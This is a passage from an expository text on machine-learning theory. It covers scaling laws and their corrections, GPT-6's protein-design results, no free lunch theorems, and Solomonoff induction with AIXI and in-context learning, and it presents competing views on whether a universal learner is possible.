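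These are small gains, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must flatten eventually. But it held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly affected it; changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 made little difference to the loss. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the result was influential because the trend's long range lets a laboratory train small, cheap models to predict how an expensive one will perform.

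"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a laboratory with ten times the computation make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. This advice is now mainly of historical interest, but developers followed it at the time, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice with over 400 training runs. They fitted the formula

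*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ,

where *L* is the log loss per token in natural logarithms, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each term has its own meaning:

- *E* is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because writers are not fully predictable.
- *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from having a finite model. It shrinks as the model grows.
- *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. It shrinks as the data grow.

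Their constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. They used their findings to design a model named Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the second term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the third is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is

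1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A predictor with this loss is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

For Gopher, which took about the same amount of compute to train, the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the data term, so it was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in subjects from astronomy to world religions. Users would notice this improvement, even though the predicted difference in log loss was less than 0.06. DeepMind had also changed the optimiser (the procedure that turns slopes into parameter updates), and this change helped somewhat.

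Chinchilla had over four times as many parameters as the largest model used to make the forecast. The scaling law carries no guarantee, but it predicted the outcome of a very expensive experiment. Supporters of program search have lacked this kind of evidence. They can cite regret bounds, which guarantee a limit on how much a predictor can lose, but the constant for real text is unknown and probably enormous.

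### Corrections to the formula

The 2022 constants were wrong, although the main recommendation was right. According to Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the published formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the paper by reading each dot's position and colour, then fitted the formula again. Their version is

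*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658,

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's two other methods. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the cause of the error. Their fitting program had averaged the errors where it should have added them up, and so it stopped too early. The paper had also rounded the exponents too much. The reported margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

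The table applies both sets of constants to both models. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly.

| Model and constants | *E* | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Gopher, 2022 | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Gopher, 2024 | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |

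The predictions differ by less than 0.04, and both formulas rank the models the same way. Their estimates of how much improvement is left differ much more. A perfect version of Chinchilla could remove another 0.25 of loss under the 2022 constants, or 0.16 under the corrected ones. Nobody can measure *E* directly, since it is estimated in the same fit as the other constants, so scaling laws give a poor estimate of how close language models are to the best possible predictor.

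The power law that Kaplan and colleagues found held up, but their advice on how to divide compute between model size and data was badly off. Hoffmann and colleagues blame the small size of most of the models and the use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Later work adds that leaving the vocabulary tables out of the parameter count distorted the trend, because those tables are a large share of a small model.

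Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy in the 2022 paper, whose parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those that a standard formula gives for the same networks. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number shifted the best ratio but kept it roughly constant across compute budgets, while adding the same number to every count made the ratio change with the budget. Kaplan and colleagues made roughly this additive error when they left the vocabulary tables out of their counts.

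### The picture in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 ratio, because it ignores the computation needed to run the model after training, which is lower for a small model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio gives the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of training computation. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens for users. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text minimizes the total computation, reducing it by 28%. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, or over 200 tokens per parameter.

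This creates a demand for text that may be hard to meet, and the 2022 formula assumes that the model sees each piece of text only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) deal with training on limited or repeated data.

Similar curves appear for data other than English prose. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code, the best model size grew as the 0.53 power of computation, compared with 0.50 for web text. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) lists extensions to images, video and mathematics, but adds that there is no settled explanation of why log loss follows a power law. Supporters of a general theory can fairly ask for one, because without it the only reason to expect a curve to continue is that it has continued so far.

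### One family of models in several fields

A scaling law predicts log loss, but a model with low loss could still be useful only for predicting text. The range of tasks one model can do is therefore separate evidence for large models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 family is a good test because the company has tried the same general-purpose models on very different work. *GPT-6 Astra* reports record results on a range of mathematics and science evaluations, and reports that the model can operate specialist scientific software. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for OpenAI's previous best model.

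The protein results are more surprising, because biologists normally use models built for protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a designer has to find a shape that performs the intended function and a sequence that folds into it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes models that do both with only reasoning and general coding tools. A researcher can switch from one protein task to another by changing the prompt, without retraining the model.

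In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each marked where a small new protein should attach. GPT-6.2 contributed the shapes of the new proteins, which it generated by writing code. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed the amino-acid sequences, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

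In other experiments it generated the sequences itself. It redesigned the binding loops of known antibodies, and 128 of 182 versions still attached to their target. Of its new sequences for known small proteins, 75 of 88 attached to one target but only 8 of 59 to another. These tasks are easier in one respect, because they start from a protein that already works.

Computer tests allow a direct comparison with the specialists. The figures come from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

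| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% (internal OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | about 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a whole protein's structure, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.38 (internal OpenAI model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general models clearly lose in the last row, though the gap is closing. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16 on the same test, and GPT-6.2 averaged 0.26 (HeadTopics, *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*, 2026). Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist cited in Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI*, expects specialised models to keep an edge on most individual tasks.

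Some scientists also suspect that the models are partly repeating proteins from their training data, and OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used. The company's best evidence against this comes from a test with three new shapes, in which 14 of 107 designed proteins attached. Two working sequences for one of the shapes differed at 44 positions. Copying one known protein would not produce that difference, but the models could still have drawn on similar proteins.

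This contest bears on whether a large trained model can be general, not on whether tuning beats theory, since the specialised models are also networks trained on data. In 2026 a single family of models writes software attacks, does advanced mathematics and designs parts of working proteins, while the agent that Veness's team derived from AIXI needed half a million steps to learn noughts and crosses. The comparison is unfair in one way, because Veness's agent started with no training data and used a tiny fraction of the computation. But supporters of large models claim that the ability to make good use of so much data and computation is their advantage.

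### How much people still tune

Nielsen objects that the winning systems Sutton cites contained far more human knowledge than Sutton acknowledges. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many from expert analysis. One detail concerned rooks behind a pawn that might soon capture something, and Deep Blue's designers considered it critical in the second game against Kasparov. In its use of features, Deep Blue applied Samuel's approach to checkers on a much larger scale. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone. Nielsen accepts that this supports Sutton, but guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

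The same suspicion applies to language models. Gradient descent sets the parameters, but people choose the architecture, the optimiser and the mixture of training data. They also design *post-training*, further training on selected examples and feedback that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. If success depends on thousands of such choices, "one simple method plus scale" is a misleading description.

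Ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it gets, can test part of this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent refinements from a small transformer and measured how much extra computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most refinements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. One set of changes reduced computation by a factor of 7.9 when combined, although their separate savings multiply to 21.7.

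Two changes mattered much more, and their benefit grew with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, to the transformer, which needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest target for the loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other was the move from Kaplan's advice on dividing computation between model size and training data to Hoffmann's. Together, the two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues can reconstruct. Most of that total is extrapolated, because the largest network in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the total is still well short of 22,000.

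Both sides can use this result. Most of the adjustments they tested made little difference, which weakens the view that large models work only because of endless small adjustments. But the result also means that scale alone was not enough, because somebody had to invent the transformer, and an LSTM with the same budget would have fallen further behind as budgets grew. The study provides little evidence about data selection, which Gundlach and colleagues consider too uncertain to include in their total, and it doesn't cover post-training. Human judgement may now matter most in these two areas.

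### Settings that carry over

Supporters of large models reply that the recipe needs tuning only once, not for each problem or model. Their claim that it carries over between problems rests on the similar scaling curves for text, code and images, and on the speech recognisers that now use the same kind of training. Proteins are another case. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a model that the company trained on protein data, where larger networks and data sets gave predictable gains much like those in language. The developers could therefore experiment on small versions before training the final one.

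The second half concerns hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Searching for good values on a full-sized model would be very expensive, so developers search on a small model and transfer the values to the large one. However, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that simply rescaling the small model's best settings doesn't guarantee that the large model will even beat the small one.

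A set of rules called μP makes it much more reliable to transfer settings from a small network to a large one. It treats each network as an approximation to an infinitely wide one. If the rules make both networks behave like the same infinite network, the same basic settings should suit both. To achieve this, μP adjusts different parts of the network differently. For example, when the width is multiplied by four, the rule for a common type of optimiser divides the learning rate of the inner layers by four. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses μP to carry settings from a network of width 48 to wider ones.

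Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, took this further at Apple. They tuned a model of 50 million parameters and used the settings they found, with no further search, in a training run with about 600 times the computation. They also tried separate settings for 13 types of component. To match the separate settings, a single shared group needed 2.3 times as much training on the small model, but only 1.32 times as much on the large one.

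Their work also shows the limits of transfer. Settings did not carry over to a different batch size (the amount of data the optimiser processes before each update) or to a longer training run until they added further rules. For instance, the learning rate has to double when the batch size quadruples. In the search on the small model, a slight change in some settings made training fail completely. People still have to tune the settings, but they can do it with less computation. The transfer rules are derived mathematically rather than found by trial and error, so the builders of large models also rely on derivation from a principle, though not on a theory of induction.

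The objection is right about where the recipe came from. No one derived the transformer from a theory of prediction, and people still select the data and design the post-training. But the objection gives much weaker support to the claim that large models are not general. The design choices behind the transformer have worked for text, code, speech and proteins, whereas Deep Blue's rule about rooks is useless outside chess. People now mostly contribute knowledge about training networks rather than knowledge about a particular subject, which is close to what Sutton recommended.

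This argument depends on having plenty of data. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. He listed protein folding among the fields where built-in knowledge helps. Predicting a whole protein's structure is also the task on which GPT-6 is furthest behind.

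## The view that no learner is universal

Some researchers think that cases like protein folding, where specialised learners still do better, are typical. They hold that every learner succeeds through assumptions that suit its problems, so there is no general method for theorists to find or for large models to approximate. Their case rests partly on mathematical results that nobody disputes, but researchers disagree about what those results imply.

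### Counting the functions that fit

The unknown function in the earlier example is defined on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 and maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Any such function is a list of 19 values, each a whole number from 0 to 18. The three observations leave 16 values free, so 19¹⁶ functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. Of these, 19¹⁵, or about 15 quintillion, also map 0 to 7, because that leaves 15 values free. The count is the same for every other value at 0, so each of the 19 possible answers is right for exactly one nineteenth of the functions that fit.

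This count is the core of the *no free lunch theorems*. A learner sees only the data, so it has to treat all 288 quintillion functions alike, and any answer it gives is right for one in 19 of them. Averaged over all functions, no statistical method, however careful, does better at unseen points than a random guess. In the best-known version, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, the labels are yes or no and every learner averages 50%. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorem measures accuracy only on examples outside the training set because reproducing the training data is usually of no interest.

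The usual statistical precautions don't help. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who holds back some observations, draws functions at random from those that fit the rest, and stops when one passes a test on the held-back points. That function's values at the unobserved points are still random. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all functions does no better. Discarding the functions that don't fit leaves equal weights on the others, so each possible value at 0 still has a probability of 1/19.

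Supporters of this view argue that a learner can beat chance on some functions only by favouring them in advance, and that it then does worse than chance on others. They don't need to assume that all functions are equally likely, which nobody believes. A preference for polynomials of low degree picks out *f*(*x*) = *x* here, but it does badly on the function that maps 0 to 9 onto 0 and 10 to 18 onto 10, which most people would also call simple. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes another version of the theorem that needs no average over functions. For every learner, there is a task that it will probably do badly but that another learner does perfectly.

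Textbooks nevertheless contain proofs that learning algorithms work. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, explains how these proofs are compatible with the claim that no learner is universal. A typical proof concerns the rule "from this class of functions, choose the one with the fewest errors on the training data". If the class is not too rich, the chosen function will probably be nearly as good as the best in the class. This holds for any suitable class, but it gives no reason to choose one class over another. Once somebody has chosen a class, the rule becomes an ordinary learner, and it fails on problems for which the class contains no good function.

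### Why past experience doesn't help

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to refute the reply that people know from experience which assumptions work. According to that reply, simple rules should do well on the next problem because they have done well on thousands of past ones.

Suppose a learner has already met many problems on the 19 numbers and eventually seen the entire function each time. There are 19¹⁹ possible functions, and each can be given a number. The series of problems is then itself a function, which maps each problem's position in the series to the number of the function that turned up. The learner has seen some values of this larger function and wants the next one. By the earlier count, all 19¹⁹ possible next values are equally common among the series that fit what the learner has seen. Past success supports a method only for someone who already assumes that the future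 will resemble the past, which is David Hume's problem of induction.

Evolution, too, produces creatures that generalise only if the original population was biased towards suitable functions. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that answer with that number survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those three correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportions, 18 out of 19 survivors die when a new number comes on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first day. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real life did start with a suitable bias, because molecules form simple machinery by chance more often than complicated machinery.

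### Putnam's argument

Most of the functions in these counts have no pattern at all. A supporter of Solomonoff's theory might therefore ask only for a predictor that learns every sequence a computer program can generate. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam, arguing against Solomonoff's old teacher Carnap, proved that no computable predictor can do even this. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof:

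1. Take any computable predictor and run it on the sequence so far.
2. Find a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2.
3. Make that the next symbol, and repeat.

The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while a program that generates the sequence has no loss.

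The sequences can be simple. For a predictor that counts 0s and 1s with add-one smoothing and ignores their order, the procedure produces 010101… if ties go to 0. The two-parameter model learns that sequence easily, but for that model the procedure produces 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever. A model with two symbols of memory would learn this second sequence, but it is also computable, so another sequence defeats it. The same is true of a Bayesian mixture to which the successful program has been added.

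Solomonoff's mixture escapes Putnam's proof only because it is incomputable. Its supporters reply that a computer can approximate it ever more closely. Sterkenburg answers that a forecaster has to stop approximating at some point and announce a probability. Nobody can follow a stopping rule that isn't computable, and a computable rule makes the forecaster a computable predictor, to which Putnam's proof applies.

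This rules out a strictly universal predictor, though the result matters less for engineering than for philosophy. Each of these sequences is built to defeat one particular predictor, and there is little reason to expect one unless an opponent has a copy of the predictor. A computable predictor could still do well on every sequence that people care about. But the proof does leave "approximate the ideal" as rather empty advice. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal computer and time limit.

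### Which universal computer

The invariance theorem implies that changing the computer in Solomonoff's theory adds at most a constant to the total loss. Hutter (2006) writes in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that the constant has a reasonable size for reasonable computers. Sterkenburg objects that the theorem is reassuring only for someone who fixes both computers before seeing the data. After seeing the data, someone can choose a second computer that makes the difference as large as they like. For example, a computer with a very short instruction for the cubic function would make 9 the favoured prediction at 0. Real learners have limited data, so they can't rely on more data to make the constant negligible.

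The choice can do much more damage to an agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct priors that make AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, follow almost any fixed policy. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the prior can give ten times as much weight to a "hell" environment as to the ordinary mixture. Hell behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

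As long as the agent obeys the policy, both predict the same observations, so no evidence reduces the weight of hell. Departing from the policy can earn at most 1/11, or about 0.09, on average. The agent therefore keeps obeying if it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1. A policy that correctly predicts only every third bit earns 1/3, so the agent sticks to it, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2.

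By Leike and Hutter's formula, the computer behind this prior needs only four extra bits to run the ordinary computer's programs. A predictor using this prior would lose about four bits in total, but the agent may never recover, because it never takes the action that would reveal the mistake.

Leike and Hutter also weaken a result in AIXI's favour, that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. They prove that the same is true of every agent, however foolish, because whenever a rival acts differently, some environment rewards the agent's choice forever and punishes the rival's. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of computer.

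Nobody has found a natural choice of universal computer. In 2010 Markus Müller let universal computers simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for each computer's long-run share, but no stable set of shares exists. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard computer, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

### Knowledge against uniform procedures

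Some engineers reached a similar view through experience with programs. Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) discusses theorem provers, which take a set of facts and try to prove or disprove a statement. These programs worked fairly well on simple problems with a few well-chosen facts, but when they were given more facts, the number of possible deductions grew exponentially and the programs stopped making progress.

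Minsky and Papert describe two responses. The "power" strategy is to look for a better procedure that works the same way on every subject, such as a faster search. The "knowledge" strategy is to look for better ways to express and use particular facts, analogies and plans. They admitted the contrast was a caricature, but preferred the knowledge strategy. They suspected that very intelligent people might have ordinary general methods and unusually good knowledge of how to organise what they know.

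Their example is a physicist who first assumes perfectly rigid bodies and no friction. The equations give infinite resistance at a certain frequency, which is absurd. The physicist recognises this result as the sign of a resonance instead of rejecting it, and builds a more realistic model for frequencies near that one. A program that only makes valid deductions would have no reason to do this.

Minsky and Papert were right that competence takes an enormous amount of knowledge. They thought the common sense needed to get to an airport would fill a small book. But they guessed wrong about how a machine could acquire it. They did not believe that knowledge could be "dumped into a massive database without organization", or that putting it in a uniformly structured network would do much good. Language models learn from vast collections of text that nobody has organized into a system of knowledge,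 and their networks consist mostly of repeated layers of the same design. Minsky and Papert's criticism of uniform search has held up better, since Levin search becomes impractical for much the same reason as the theorem provers.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make the modern version of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. Tasks that share parameters can also pull those parameters in conflicting directions, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They expect a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry to be worse at predicting protein structures than a specialist,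 unless it develops specialised parts internally.

They accept Sutton's bitter lesson. They think builders will need to know less and less about proteins, but that a system will still gain from concentrating on proteins.

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people are general learners. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human chess player in history, yet they say a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and the entrepreneur Elon Musk objected that this view confuses general with universal intelligence, because a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so people can manage only a tiny fraction of possible tasks.

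The argument from limited resources is stronger than the appeal to the no free lunch theorems, which apply to specialised models too. Averaged over all functions, even AlphaFold does no better than chance. The theorems average over mostly patternless tasks, so they can't show whether the tasks people care about have enough in common for one model to learn them together. OpenAI's protein results give some support to each side, since the specialised models did better on one of the three computer tests and the general models did better on the other two.

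### What real problems have in common

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems have a great deal in common because their data are compressible. Such data are rare among all possible data. Of all the bit strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. To test real data, they trained networks to predict the labels in image collections and in tables from many fields. They added up the bits needed for the compressed network, the code to run it and the corrections to its predictions. For most of the data sets, the total was far below the number of bits needed to list the labels, so the labels were very unlikely to be random.

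They also prove their own no free lunch theorem, which shows that learning fails on random labels because the data contain nothing to learn. In compressing such labels, a classifier can almost certainly save no more bits than its own description takes, apart from small terms. A classifier with a 10,000-bit description, applied to a million random labels, can therefore save at most about 0.01 bits per label.

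If real data tend to be simple, a learner that favours simplicity could work in many fields. Goldblum and colleagues looked for this bias in networks designed for images by training them on tables about airline delays and clicks, with each entry treated as a pixel. The networks learned from the tables despite their lack of spatial structure, which suggests that the networks' inductive bias suits much more than images.

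Where problems do need different models, a program can choose between them by testing each on held-out data, and the whole procedure counts as one learner. Even with many models to choose from, the winner's measured error is usually a good guide to its true error. If the program tests 1,000 models on 10,000 held-out examples, a standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use implies, with 99% confidence, that the winner's true error rate is at most 2.4 percentage points above the measured one. With a million models, the margin rises to 3.0 points.

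Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute these findings, but they ask what the simplicity is relative to. Every predictor amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, so calling one "biased towards simplicity" doesn't distinguish it from the others unless the language is specified. The evidence that real problems are simple also comes from past problems, so the count for series of problems applies to it too. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have justified induction, but it does little to weaken the more modest claim that a shared bias explains why similar networks have worked on images, text and tables.

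### What a rival would have to know

Ebtekar and colleagues offer an answer that doesn't require the world to be simple. They compare a predictor with rivals that somebody could obtain, rather than with every possible rival. They call everything a designer has access to, including software, stored data and the web, an *information vantage point*. The text of *Hamlet* is accessible despite its length, because a short command can fetch it from the web, but next year's sports results are not. They then give Solomonoff's predictor access to the whole vantage point, and it gives more weight to programs that are short given that access.

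Their theorem shows that, on any sequence, the predictor's total log loss exceeds a rival's by at most a constant plus the information about that sequence that is in the rival's code but not in the vantage point. This information is measured as the number of bits by which access to the rival's code would reduce the predictor's loss.

In the proof, the predictor could run the rival if it had access to the rival's code, so its loss would be at most the rival's plus a constant. Its loss is higher without that access, and the information is defined as the difference between its loss with and without the code.

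Under the older bound, a rival could beat the ideal predictor by as many bits as it takes to describe the rival. Under the new one, even a rival with a million bits of code can gain no more than a constant if those bits are unrelated to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a program cannot create information about the data from nothing, even with random numbers. On average, the rivals a program writes contain at most about as many bits of new information about the data as the program has in its own code. To do much better than the ideal predictor, an engineer would need information about the data that the predictor lacks.

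Unlike the counting argument, the theorem also gives a reason to treat *f*(*x*) = *x* and the cubic differently. It is easy to write a program that selects *f*(*x*) = *x* after the first observation. A program that selects the cubic before receiving all three observations would need the equivalent of those observations in its code.

The choice of computer also matters less. If the designer has a better programming language, its interpreter is part of the vantage point, so a program only has to point to it. The constant still depends on a reference computer, but Ebtekar and colleagues say one can choose a computer that keeps the constant small.

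The guarantee is only comparative, so if the data have no pattern, this predictor fails along with all the others. It also applies only to log loss. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, an adversary can choose a sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time, even though either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time.

In practice, the theorem's largest limitation is that it assumes unlimited computing time. Suppose a well-known cryptographic random-number generator produces a million bits from a secret 256-bit seed. The ideal predictor can in effect try every seed, so it loses only about 256 bits plus a constant. No real learner can try 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so it can't distinguish the sequence from noise and loses about a million bits. A rival with the seed in its code loses almost nothing. The theorem limits the rival's advantage over the ideal predictor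 to about 256 bits, but its advantage over any real learner is thousands of times larger.

A computer can approximate the ideal by sharing its time among all programs, much as Levin search does. This approximation competes with every rival that is both short and fast, but, as with Levin search, the computing time it needs grows exponentially with the rival's length. Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyze the trade-off between data and computing time. They recommend the bound as a target for general systems mainly when those systems have far more computation than the specialist they compete with. When the two have similar amounts, the specialist that Goldfeder and colleagues describe could win without knowing anything extra, because it uses all its computation on one task.

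The same gap affects what counts as an invention. Ebtekar and colleagues write that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. With finite computation, finding such a design may take most of the effort, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much computation that requires.

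## The view that large models come to learn a general method

Nobody can run Solomonoff's mixture, but some researchers think that training a large network does most of the computation in advance. In their view, a network that predicts enough different kinds of sequence well has to become a general learner, because any narrower predictor would do worse. The two approaches would then be compatible, since the theory would define the best predictor and gradient descent on log loss would be a practical way to approach it.

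### From log loss to the Bayesian mixture

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, set out the main argument, which starts from how training data arise. Each training sequence comes from some task, such as a coin with a particular bias or a type of document. Task ν turns up with probability *w*(ν) and then produces a sequence *x* with probability ν(*x*). The network receives the sequence but not the name of the task. The overall probability of *x* is therefore

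ξ(*x*) = the sum of *w*(ν) × ν(*x*) over all tasks ν,

which is a Bayesian mixture with the task frequencies as its prior. If a network gives *x* the probability ρ(*x*), its log loss is

−log ρ(*x*) = −log ξ(*x*) + log(ξ(*x*)/ρ(*x*)).

Averaging over all the sequences that the tasks produce gives

expected log loss = entropy of ξ + divergence of ρ from ξ.

The entropy depends only on the data, so training can't change it. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when ρ and ξ are the same, so the best possible network is the mixture.

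Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each training sequence is two tosses of a coin drawn at random. The probability is 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails, and 0.09 for each mixed result, so the entropy is 1.68 bits. A network that always predicts even odds has an average loss of 2 bits per sequence, so its divergence from the mixture is 0.32 bits. It can remove this divergence only by giving a probability of 0.82 to a second toss that matches the first. Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the coin is the heads-heavy kind with probability 0.9, so the probability of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

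No coin in the bag has a bias of 0.82. The network's parameters are fixed after training, so it has to infer from the first toss which coin is probably being tossed. This is *in-context learning*, or adapting to a task from examples in the input without changing the parameters. Genewein and colleagues argue that a model with very low log loss on varied tasks must learn in this way. By the usual regret bound, the perfect mixture loses at most about 20 bits in identifying a task that supplies one training sequence in a million.

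The argument also implies that if a task has any weight in the training data, some prompt will make the mixture concentrate on it, though no prompt can do so for a task with no weight. For example, a prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails would make the mixture concentrate on a coin with a bias of 0.7.

### A universal prior over tasks

So far the tasks could be anything, and a network trained on coins learns only about coins. To learn Solomonoff induction, a network needs training data from all computer programs, with shorter programs more likely. *Learning Universal Predictors* describes how to make such data by following Solomonoff's coin-toss definition, feeding random bits to a universal computer and recording what it prints. In practice, programmers must limit the programs' length, running time and output. As they raise these limits and collect more samples, the best predictor for the data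 approaches Solomonoff's.

Most programs whose bits come from fair coin tosses print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that programs can instead be chosen in almost any computable way that can produce every finite string and makes a program's probability shrink towards zero as the program gets longer. The result is still Solomonoff's predictor, but for a different universal computer. One such way of choosing programs made interesting ones 137 times as common.

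Genewein and colleagues use this theorem to justify training on the internet. Text, code and mathematics come from a huge variety of processes, so they treat a large collection as a sample from a biased but roughly universal prior. This is the weakest step in the argument. The theorem holds only if every program has some weight, and they acknowledge that human data don't cover the output of every program. They also describe transformers as bounded, non-universal machines. Nobody has defined what counts as one "task" in web text. If a task lies outside the training distribution, the theory gives no guarantee, and any success must come from the inductive bias of the architecture.

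The proof also assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training will find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and admit that granting them makes the conclusion nearly a tautology.

### What a small training gap can hide

In practice, training does not reach the ideal mixture. Genewein and colleagues divide a network's loss on a single source into the source's entropy, the ideal mixture's regret and the network's gap from the mixture. Training measures this gap on average over all tasks, so the gap on one source can be large even when the average is small. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng work out how much the two can differ.

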